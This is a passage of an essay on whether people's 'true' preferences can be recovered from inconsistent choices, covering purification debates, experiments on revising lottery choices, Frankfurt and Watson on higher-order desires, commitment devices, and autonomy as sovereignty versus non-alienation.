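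SuperReasoner's knowledge doesn't tell him how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasoning leaves that open, he will still feel Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and he can act on it without breaking any rule of reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a ranking where his reasons ran out, and it would be strange to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

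The example shows that removing Joe's errors might not uncover a preference, though it doesn't prove that he has none. If SuperReasoner could choose either way, the director overrides no settled preference of Joe's by putting the fruit at the front, but she can't claim to have corrected a mistake.

### Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had criticised for endorsing purification, replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. He described a Joe who is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and so he would rather have the fruit.

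Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, responded by describing Joe's character differently. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, he decides that this is a day to be spontaneous. Later, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he deeply regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on when he is asked.

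Hunger can influence what people think they will want on another day. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, more of them chose unhealthy snacks when asked in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than when asked after lunch.

Hausman and his critics are describing two different men, and one could find out which of them Joe resembles by asking him both at the counter and at the mirror. If he says at the counter, hungry and reaching for the cake, that he wishes he wouldn't take it, then he is akratic, meaning he acts against his own judgement, and Hausman can explain his mistake without any inner agent. If he thinks at the counter that the cake is a good idea and changes his mind at the mirror, there is no obvious reason to put his regret above his earlier judgement.

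### Repairing an inconsistent set of attitudes

Defenders of purification can also avoid the inner agent by looking only at how Joe's attitudes fit together and ignoring the process that produced them. On this view, his purified preferences are the ones he would have if his beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as little change as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires taking the fruit, and knows he can take it, but intends to take the cake. Replacing that last intention with an intention to take the fruit makes him consistent.

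This definition avoids the charge of bad psychology because it doesn't require Joe to contain a flawless reasoner. But Joe would be just as consistent if he kept the intention to take the cake and gave up on staying healthy, which is also a single change. One could reply that giving up on health is the larger change because it would upset many of his other plans. If that didn't settle the matter, one could appeal to the common view that health is good for people. That view is sensible, but Joe may not share it, and the aim was to go by his own judgement.

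He could also drop the belief that he must take the fruit today to stay healthy. This may be the best repair, because the belief is probably false.

### Choices a person would repeat

Ferreira proposes to let people decide which of their choices count. For example, Norah chooses an apple over a Snickers bar for the following week. A week later, she can choose again and takes the Snickers. An observer later asks what she would now want to choose if she faced both situations again. She says she would take the Snickers both times.

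| Which choices count | Verdict on Norah's snacks |
|---|---|
| Those that no other choice contradicts | Neither is better |
| Those she makes after calm deliberation | The apple is better |
| Those she would now want to repeat | The Snickers is better |

The verdict in the second row assumes that Norah deliberated calmly about the distant snack and took the immediate one on impulse. Ferreira doubts that deliberation deserves this much trust. People can think carefully about travel insurance, buy the standard policy, and soon wish they had bought the premium one. They are also happy with many things they do out of habit.

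Confirmed choices, as Ferreira calls them, are also a better guide when people change their minds. If Norah used to order pork chops but now orders the vegetable roast because she has come to care about animal suffering, her old orders conflict with her new ones. Under Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, neither dish would then be better for her. Ferreira would ignore the pork chop orders because Norah no longer wants to make that choice.

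Someone who smokes every day but says she would like to quit is a harder case. Since she doesn't confirm her choice to smoke, Ferreira won't infer that smoking is better for her. But she has no confirmed choice not to smoke either, because she has never made that choice. Ferreira advises a government to leave smoking legal and offer free medical consultations to those who want to quit. The same reasoning applies to Ana's tickets on a Sunday. Her brother can't cite her purchases as proof that the tickets are good for her, and she has made no confirmed choice to save that he could cite instead.

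On Friday, though, Ana might confirm the purchase. Joe might confirm the cake at the counter and the fruit at the mirror. Ferreira accepts that a person's answer holds only for the time they are asked, and calls confirmed choices a fallible guide to welfare. So the proposal doesn't find a single true preference behind Joe's changing judgements, but it has the advantage that the observer no longer decides which of his choices to throw out.

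It also depends on honest answers. Oliver warns that smokers may say they want to quit because they think the interviewer wants to hear it.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

If people choose inconsistently by mistake, one would expect them to change something when the inconsistency is pointed out. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) reported trying this on himself, using a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. One ticket is drawn from a hundred, and the prizes are as follows:

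| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Savage did too at first, although his own theory of rational choice ruled this out. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so he thought they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, gambles 1 and 3 both pay a certain $500,000, while gambles 2 and 4 both give ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage asked himself whether he would give up the certain $500,000 for those chances. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

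Infante and colleagues reply that he could have become consistent by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead. Under his theory, he had to change one of his choices, and he decided which by trusting his reaction to a further question. Someone else might trust a different reaction. Oliver sees no need to change either choice, because only gamble 1 offers certainty, which frees people from worry.

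Slovic and Tversky (1974) explained the reasoning behind the puzzle to people who had made the same choices as Savage. By Oliver's account, these people generally didn't want to change their answers. Oliver reports that the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein found something similar with people who chose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Most stood by their answers after she explained to them what they had done.

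Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result with a more elaborate experiment. They used coloured circles to explain six rules of consistent choice, and asked participants whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. The participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to 30 dollars, in which they could break the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed them where their choices conflicted with rules they had adopted. The participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was. All of these decisions could affect what they were paid.

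Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 224 people for laboratory sessions at Ohio State University and another 500 for a shorter online study of one rule. In the laboratory, participants adopted the rules about 85% of the time, but those who adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't adopted it. When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in just over a third.

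So when people resolved a conflict, they usually sided with the rule. But this average hides large differences between the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, analysed the same data again, one rule at a time. Nielsen and Rehbeck had included an absurd counterpart to each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Bayle and colleagues checked whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit the absurd one:

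| Rule | What it requires | More revision than for the absurd version? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | Yes |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | Yes |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with better chances of a high prize, whatever counts as high | No clear evidence |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, still do so when each is mixed with the same third lottery | No clear evidence |
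| Branch independence | Don't change your pick when a part that both lotteries share is swapped for another | No clear evidence |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do | No clear evidence |

They then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. Their result for independence, the rule people break in Allais's puzzle, agrees with Slovic and Tversky's. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept breaking independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it.

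Bayle and colleagues suspect that people don't notice when they have broken the more complicated rules. This is plausible for dominance, since hardly anyone would knowingly take a lottery with worse chances all round, but less plausible for consistency, which is a very simple rule. Some people who picked A once and B the next time may have liked them equally, which Nielsen and Rehbeck's design couldn't detect. Either way, people can leave a choice unchanged without standing by it. Slovic and Tversky's study gives better evidence of people standing by their choices, because someone had explained the argument to the participants.

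Revision is also ambiguous evidence of a true preference. A person who changes her choice to fit a rule shows that she accepts the rule and cares more about it than about that choice, but this doesn't show that she had the new preference all along. Savage may well have formed his preference for gamble 3 while working through the tickets. The difference may not matter to a friend who only wants to help the person choose. But it matters to an economist who hopes to calculate her purified preferences from her old choices without talking to her, because those choices may not determine how she would revise them.

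### Pressure from the experimenter

Participants may also revise their choices because they think they are supposed to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and Humphrey and Kruse's both involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by not suggesting that participants should change anything, or that they should change their choices rather than drop the rule. They also included the absurd rules as a precaution. Participants adopted these only about 10% of the time, and 64.5% of participants adopted none, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix.

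This is good evidence that people weren't agreeing to whatever they were shown. But they could still have recognised which rules looked like the right answer. A more demanding test would offer an attractive rule that conflicts with independence, such as "if one option is certain, take it". If people adopted that rule too, and changed their choices to fit it, their revisions would be better evidence of the appeal of neat rules than of what they had wanted before.

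In the online study, people who did worse on a short reasoning test were more likely to change their choices to follow the rule. They might have made more careless errors to begin with, or they might have been easier to influence. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive.

Slovic and Tversky's participants presumably also felt some pressure to agree, since a researcher had just explained why their choices were supposedly irrational. They mostly kept their choices anyway, which that pressure can't explain.

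### When nobody can ask

Sometimes the person cannot confirm or revise the corrected preferences. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical risks to his health, but his answers contradict each other. Bleichrodt et al. propose fitting the answers to a model of how people actually respond to risk, in which a probability p is given a different weight, w(p). The doctor then replaces w(p) with p, removes any extra weight the patient gave to losses, and picks the treatment that ranks highest.

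In Allais's puzzle, this correction would remove the special appeal of certainty. People make the usual choices if the step from a 99% to a 100% chance matters to them sufficiently more than the step from 10% to 11%, that is, if w(1) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). After the correction, both steps count for exactly 0.01. Infante and colleagues ask what error this corrects. People answering the puzzle know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. A patient who gives extra weight to certainty may simply value it, whereas Ana is making an error if she believes her chance of winning is ten times what it is.

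The doctor still has to treat the patient. Infante and colleagues do not object to her using the method for what they call regularisation, which means tidying data to fit a model. They compare it to a study of unemployment that assigns every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none. The doctor can tell the family that she made the best choice she could from conflicting answers, but not that it was what the patient truly wanted.

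## Which part of a divided person speaks for her

Unlike an unconscious patient who has given conflicting answers, Ana can say which of her conflicting wants she stands by. On Friday she wants to buy a ticket and also wants to keep her money. If her brother asks which want she would like to act on, she says keeping her money. Several philosophers have held that such an answer identifies what a person truly wants, because a want is her own when she endorses it.

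### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of this view in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, like Caplan's meta-preferences. For example, a man curious about addiction might want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting to act on it. If a person wants a particular desire to move him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

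Frankfurt describes three addicts who have the same physical addiction and take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it every way he can think of. Because he wants his desire to abstain to win, he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own desire. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to bring the craving back if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will.

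A record of only how much each man took would show no difference between them, and Ana's purchases don't show which of them she resembles. Even her answer to her brother doesn't prove that she isn't a wanton, since people can give an opinion about their desires when asked and not care about it at any other time.

Frankfurt doesn't require second-order volitions to be wise or moral. He allows that a person may form them on a whim, and that people can be as ambivalent and self-deceived about them as about their ordinary desires. So Ana could be deceiving herself about which desire she wants to act on, just as she could be about whether she wants to save.

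### Wanting and valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agreed that a person can take one side of her own conflict, but distinguished wanting something from valuing it, which means judging it good or worth doing. His examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything in favour of the act, not even a small merit outweighed by its drawbacks.

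More often, people value what they want but want it too much. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a celibate who thinks sex is good but another kind of life is better. Only the celibate thinks he loses something by abstaining. If Ana thinks the draw is fun but savings matter more, she is like the celibate, and her brother would serve her values better by helping her keep to one ticket a week than by helping her stop altogether.

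According to Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. He admits that crediting most people with such a coherent plan is something of a fiction. He also warns against assuming that the disapproving side of a person expresses her values. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though she sees no reason to stay in it. Her guilt comes from her upbringing alone and, like a craving, does not express her own judgement.

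This helps with the gay teenager who wishes he were straight, since his shame may be like that guilt, but only if he sees nothing wrong with being gay when he thinks about it calmly. In 1960, many gay people would have said it was wrong even after thinking about it calmly.

### Why a higher want should count for more

Watson objected that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are simply more desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them a special position. A person could also be a wanton about her second-order volitions, meaning that she doesn't care which of them wins. If a third-order desire is needed to settle that, the same question arises about the third order.

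Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to want this, he can reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire. Watson thought this reply was either lame or a concession that commitment matters rather than the order of a desire.

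Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared committing to a desire with checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum twice can stop without being arbitrary if she is satisfied that the answer is right. This is a fair reply to the charge that the series of higher-order desires has to stop at an arbitrary point. But checking a sum makes the answer more likely to be correct, and wholehearted commitment need not make a choice more likely to be right. It shows that a person has stopped arguing with herself, but she may have stopped out of stubbornness.

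In Watson's own explanation, people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only then, if at all, which desire they would like to be moved by. He adds that a person can't disown all her values at once, because she can reject some only by relying on others. She could, however, disown all her cravings and still have a point of view. This gives a reason, missing from Frankfurt's hierarchy alone, to connect a person more closely with her values than with her cravings.

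However, people don't always side with their own judgement of what is best. Watson conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that someone can throw herself into something she doesn't think best without feeling overpowered. Ana may be like this on some Fridays. If she says "this is silly, and I'm doing it", her brother can't assume that her judgement, rather than the purchase, speaks for her.

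### Endorsement that someone else arranged

In the introduction to his anthology, Watson raised another problem with the example of the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. The citizens want to do their work and want that desire to move them, so on Frankfurt's account they have all the freedom of will anyone could ask for. Watson thought brainwashing and indoctrination needed separate treatment. He admitted in a footnote that the objection applied equally to his own theory, since the citizens also value what the state has trained them to value.

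Frankfurt thought that the source of a desire doesn't matter. He imagined that someone had deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Both might then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. This seems right about blame. But in Frankfurt's example the other person supplies only the craving, and the addict himself welcomes it. In Huxley's novel, the state also makes its citizens welcome the desires it gives them, so it is much less clear that their contentment settles what they want.

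John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed adding a condition about the past. Roughly, a desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist the process that gave it to her, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. If a woman drops an ambition once she realises that her father instilled it, the ambition fails this test. Ana could apply it to her thrift by asking whether she minds having learned it from relatives who sneer at lotteries. The test works less well for Huxley's citizens, because a state that conditions people thoroughly enough can make them grateful for the conditioning.

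### Huckleberry Finn

Even when a person's endorsement is really her own, it can be badly wrong. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he has been taught that helping Jim escape is stealing from Jim's owner, an old woman who has never harmed Huck. He sets off in the canoe to give Jim up, but when two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell them the truth. He says the man is white, and afterwards concludes that he was too weak to do right.

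In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described Huck's dilemma as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Every reason Huck can state favours turning Jim in, and he has only his feelings against it. Bennett compared him with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged that mass murder strained the sympathies of decent men and praised his officers for overcoming them. Bennett concluded that people should test their principles against their sympathies, though he didn't think sympathy should always win.

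Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. On the raft, Huck has talked with Jim and seen him hope and worry, and he has come to perceive Jim as a person much like himself, although he never puts this into words. On Arpaly's reading, this perception stops him from betraying Jim, so he acts for a good reason while believing that he is doing wrong.

Arpaly also gives an example that raises no great moral issue. Emily is convinced that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she has grown restless and unhappy. Her feelings are a response to plenty of evidence that the programme is wrong for her, which she hasn't considered when deliberating. She quits on what seems to her an irrational impulse. Arpaly argues that quitting may be more rational than following her best judgement.

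On Frankfurt's account, Huck is like the unwilling addict, because he wants his desire to do his duty to win and it loses. By Watson's test, Huck's values are those of his neighbours, because he accepts the justification for returning Jim and would repeat it in a cool moment. Watson's remarks about upbringing don't change this result, even though Huck's conscience comes from the slave-owning society he grew up in. The woman who felt guilty about divorce saw no justification for staying married, whereas Huck thinks returning Jim is justified.

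Huck's case doesn't show that behaviour is usually the better guide. His behaviour was better because it responded to something important that his principles left out. An addict, by contrast, can learn very little from a craving about whether heroin is worth taking. Ana's brother could therefore ask what her purchases respond to. If she buys more tickets after dull or lonely weeks, they may be meeting a need that she forgets about when she praises saving on Sundays. If she buys them whenever she passes the counter, however her week has gone, he is less likely to learn anything from them.

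### 100 dollars today or 120 next month

Huck disagrees with himself at a single moment. People also disagree with their own past and future judgements, and they may endorse what they are doing every time. Suppose Ana can spend 100 dollars today or have 120 next month, and that she counts anything later than today at 0.7 of its value:

| When she decides | Value of spending the 100 | Value of having 120 a month later | What she prefers |
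|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | Spending |
| A month ahead | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | Saving |

A month ahead, both options lie in the future, so a person discounts both and prefers the larger sum. On the day, she discounts only the saving.

Impatience alone wouldn't produce this reversal. If Ana multiplied by 0.7 for every month of delay, then a month ahead she would value the 120 dollars at 0.7 × 0.7 × 120 = 58.80, against 70 for spending. She would plan to spend and then do so. The reversal also requires the later sum to be between 100 and about 143 dollars (100 ÷ 0.7). At 150 dollars, she would save even on the day, because 0.7 × 150 is 105.

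Economists who use this model often side with the plan and treat the 0.7 as an error. One reason to agree is that Ana in every earlier month would choose to save, and only the Ana who spends disagrees. People also need some protection against later changes of mind to finish anything that takes years. But planning to save is easy for the earlier Ana, who isn't the one going without on the day. If people living elsewhere voted unanimously that she should skip dinner, she wouldn't have to accept that they knew best, and the same could be said of her earlier selves.

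Some people would side with the plan because Ana was calmer when she made it, but that is a different reason and can lead to a different answer. The calculation doesn't include her mood, so she could spend the 100 dollars after an hour's quiet thought and still be present-biased. She could also have sworn off all spending in a panic over a letter from her bank, then calmly decided a month later that one evening out would do no harm. Someone who trusts the calmer Ana would let her go out, even though trusting the earlier Ana would mean holding her to the vow.

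Watson's account of values favours what a person judges when she is calm, whenever that is. He points out that a desire can colour her judgement for as long as it lasts, so that she thinks its object worth having only while she craves it. He contrasts this with the belief that it is worth eating when hungry, which people still hold after a meal. Ana's brother could ask her on Sunday whether a ticket is worth buying on a day when she really feels like one. If she says yes, her Friday judgement agrees with her Sunday one. If she says it never is, and thinks otherwise only at the counter, then her judgement there probably comes from the craving.

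A person can decide calmly and still not know something that matters to the decision. A woman may calmly plan to give birth without pain relief, then ask for it in the middle of labour. She is less calm than when she made the plan, but she now knows how bad the pain is, and few midwives would refuse her.

### Whether people mean it when they say they want to change

If Ana's wish to save were only for show, as Alexander's Cynic says of such wishes, there would be little reason to ask which moment's preference has authority. A sacrifice that makes sense only if she means what she says would be better evidence than her words. If she had to give up 20 dollars on the spot for breaking her plan, spending would be worth 80 to her on the day and saving 84, so she would save. A present-biased person who foresees her own weakness might therefore agree to the penalty in advance, while someone who just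 wants to spend would turn it down.

Caplan has cited the low demand for Stickk, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions, as a sign that few people who make resolutions really want to change. In a footnote to *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Alexander answers that this would follow only if the balance of power in the mind were different when people decide about Stickk than when they make other decisions. An urge that can make someone break a resolution to stop drinking can presumably also keep her from signing up for a contract.

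Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer randomly chosen smokers a savings account. Those who accepted deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back without interest, and if they failed, it went to charity. Of the smokers who received the offer, 11% accepted.

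Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers in the control group. That average includes everyone who turned the offer down. If the offer affected only the 11 percent who signed, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11). The difference remained when the researchers gave surprise tests after a year, by which time nobody had a deposit to lose.

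The smokers who signed are unlikely to have been making excuses, since a smoker who wanted sympathy without quitting could have had it without risking any money. About two-thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their money, which suggests that they were too optimistic about quitting, but people can be too optimistic about something they sincerely want. It is harder to tell what the 89% who declined wanted. Some of them may have liked smoking, and others may have wanted to quit but correctly expected to fail.

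Far more people use a limit when nothing is at stake. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a random group of them an app for setting daily limits on their own screen time, without paying them to use it. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. From a model fitted to these and other results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Unlike the measured 22 minutes, this estimate depends on treating the time people planned to spend on their phones as the right amount, which is a normative assumption in favour of the earlier self.

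*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for caution. In its experiment, 1,248 gym members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment can never pay more than the unconditional one, so the usual interpretation is that people who choose it want to bind themselves. Many chose it, and it made them exercise more.

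But Carrera and colleagues also offered the reverse contract, which paid only if people went to the gym fewer than a certain number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Hardly anyone can have wanted to commit to both, so many of these choices were probably confused or made for some other reason, such as to please the researchers. Giving participants information designed to make them more aware of their self-control problems also reduced demand for the contracts, when it should have increased demand if people chose them because they understood their own weakness.

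These results weaken the case for treating any commitment as proof of a sincere wish, and they give reason to doubt that some of the smokers who signed were sincere. But they don't easily explain why the offer still affected nicotine test results after a year. At least some people who say they want to change mean it enough to pay for it, so such talk is not always an excuse. Whether a sincere wish is also the wish of the person's "true self" is a separate question, and psychologists have studied how people answer it.

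### Finding the true self on the side of the good

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people's own moral views affect what they take to be another person's true self. In their first study, 130 people read about individuals whose behaviour had changed, such as a deadbeat father. They then said whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self (the deepest, most essential part of him), from a surface self he had picked up from society, or from neither. They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better than when it was for the worse.

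The second study, with 201 people, used changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently. Each group tended to see the true self in the changes that matched its own values. Another study described a man who is attracted to other men and believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. Whether the side they approved of was a feeling or a belief generally made no difference.

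Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans recruited online, and both findings held up. They measured each effect on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how much of the variation in people's answers it explains. When people had to choose between the true self and the alternatives, the preference for good changes fell from 0.39 in the original to 0.20. The effect of politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. The direction of the political effect is clear, but its size remains uncertain because the two estimates are so far apart and the two teams measured people's politics and answers somewhat differently.

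Lee and Feldman also checked whether people were simply assigning socially normal behaviour to the true self. The correlations were mostly weak, reaching at most 0.21 in the first study and 0.30 in the second. The study of the man in conflict over his sexuality is the closest of the three to Ana's situation, but Lee and Feldman did not repeat it, because they considered religion a sensitive topic on which American opinion changes quickly.

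Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses these findings to argue against Frankfurt's approach. In his first example, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people say the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have generally explained that this is because she rejects it. In his second, Sandra is strongly averse to heroin and wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion just as firmly, but few people would say her true self wants heroin. Knobe concludes that people judge by whether the desire is good, not by whether she rejects it.

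To keep people's attitudes to heroin from affecting their answers, Knobe imagines a student who feels drawn to one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. He reports that most people then think her true self lies in her attraction to the first subject rather than in her considered judgement. His post gives no figures for this, and people may see a student's fascination with a subject as good in itself, in which case this example isn't neutral either.

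These findings are about how people use the idea of a true self, and Frankfurt could reply that most people use it badly. But his theory gets much of its appeal from the example of the unwilling addict. If readers side with that addict because they disapprove of drugs, the example does little to support the theory.

The same doubt applies to Huck. Most readers feel that the boy who protects Jim is the real one. But a different boy might believe his abolitionist parents, who taught him to help fugitives, and still be so repelled by the man on his raft that he turns the man in. He too would be acting on a feeling against his considered judgement, yet few would call the repulsion his true self. Huck's story is still good evidence that a person's considered judgement can be a worse guide to what he should do than his feelings, but not that his behaviour shows who he really is.

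Anyone who claims to know what another person truly wants should therefore suspect that he is describing what he himself approves of. Ana's brother can test this by imagining a sister who saves every cent out of habit and sincerely wishes she could waste a little on fun. If he would say that the side of her that favours saving is the real one in both cases, he isn't judging by what his sister endorses. He may have good reasons for favouring saving, but he should present them as his own, not as a discovery about her.

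One can also decline to choose which side is the real person. In 2011, The Dish's *The True Self* quoted Knobe on the case of Mark Pierpont, a Christian who urged gay people to resist their attractions and struggled with his own. Noah Millman, a writer who responded to Knobe, guessed that Pierpont would see his real self as the one in conflict. Millman wrote that Pierpont's desires and his repression "both come from him," rather than from the devil and from society. This is often the most accurate description of a divided person, but it leaves open which side to help.

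### What patients say about anorexia

Doctors who treat anorexia have to side with one part of the patient or the other, because the illness can kill, and they can't always rely on the patient to disown it. Tan, Hope and Stewart (2003), in *Anorexia nervosa and personal identity*, interviewed ten young women aged 13 to 21 diagnosed with anorexia, and some of their parents. Some patients described the illness as separate from themselves, like another person inside them who had taken over. Others described it as part of who they were. One said her whole personality would be different if it disappeared by magic, and another would have refused such a cure because she saw anorexia as her identity.

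Correcting factual mistakes would not have helped most of these patients. In *Competence to refuse treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2003), Tan and colleagues report that the patients generally did well on a standard test of understanding and reasoning about treatment. (The next section discusses whether that is enough for legal capacity.) Some knew that they could die but considered being thin so important that death mattered little by comparison.

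A patient who experiences anorexia as an intruder and wants it gone resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and her doctor can take her side against the illness. A patient who calls it her identity resembles the willing addict, so on Frankfurt's account her refusal of food is her own. Tan and colleagues suggest that values like hers may be products of the disorder and therefore deserve less weight. This is plausible if they appeared with the illness and fade as she recovers. But religious values can also appear with a conversion and fade with a loss of faith, and few people would call them symptoms for that reason alone. To give the patient's values less weight, the doctor also has to rely on the fact that starvation affects the mind, and on a judgement that thinness isn't worth dying for.

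That judgement is surely right, and it is the kind that leads observers to see the healthy girl as the real one. Interviews with only ten patients can't show how common either description is, but they do show that a doctor who tells every patient "this isn't you, it's the anorexia" will be repeating what some of them say about themselves and contradicting others. If he treats one of those others against her will, he can tell her that she is in danger of dying and may later be glad he stepped in, without claiming that she secretly wants to eat.

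## What respect for a person's agency requires

A doctor who feeds a patient against her will has to justify overruling her, even if he makes no claim about what she secretly wants. He would probably say that he respects her, and Ana's brother would say the same about Ana, but people mean different things by respect. These differences matter if Ana gives her brother 10 dollars on Sunday, asks him to keep it until Saturday, and then asks for it back on Friday evening.

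### The final say and the deeper commitments

In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's affairs, and non-alienation is living a life that fits one's deep commitments. A woman who always gets her way but keeps choosing things she despises has sovereignty but is alienated. If a father, without asking his son, arranges exactly the life the son values, the son is not alienated but lacks sovereignty.

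If respect means leaving Ana the final say, her brother should seemingly return the money on Friday, because that is what she has now decided. But having charge of one's money includes being able to commit it. We don't usually think a landlord disrespects his tenant by holding her to a lease. Ana has a better claim to change her mind than the tenant does, though, because the landlord has his own interest in the lease, while her brother holds the cash only for her sake. He could avoid much of the difficulty by asking her on Sunday what he should do if she wants the money early. If she tells him to refuse whatever she says, she has made a decision about this situation. If they never discussed it, her request on Friday is the only decision she has made about taking the money back early.

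If respecting Ana means serving her deeper commitments, her brother should keep the money if thrift is one of them and return it if she cares more about small pleasures. He might even hide her purse without being asked. This account explains why it can be kind to stop a friend from doing something she would be ashamed of. But the brother has to work out what Ana's commitments are, and people tend to see their own values in someone else's true self. If he guesses wrong, Ana loses the final say and gets nothing in return.

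Injustice can also shape a person's commitments. In separate work on preferences that people adapt to their circumstances, Enoch argues that preferences shaped this way are less autonomous, which weakens the case against interfering with them. Suppose Ana plays the lottery because she grew up among people whom no bank would serve, and concluded that saving was for others. Her fondness for the lottery would then deserve less deference as an expression of who she is. She could still be entitled to the final say, and Enoch keeps his political conclusions tentative partly because sovereignty matters too.

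### What she would have agreed to

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger often appeals to hypothetical consent, meaning what the patient would have agreed to if asked. She has made no decision for him to respect, but he can still act in line with her values. Enoch argued in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) that hypothetical consent matters because it can protect people from alienation (being treated in ways that conflict with their values), although it can't replace sovereignty (making the decision themselves).

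That explains why the surgeon's reasoning doesn't apply to Ana. If her brother thinks she would agree to let him keep the 10 dollars, he can ask her. If she says no, he can't use hypothetical consent to override her refusal.

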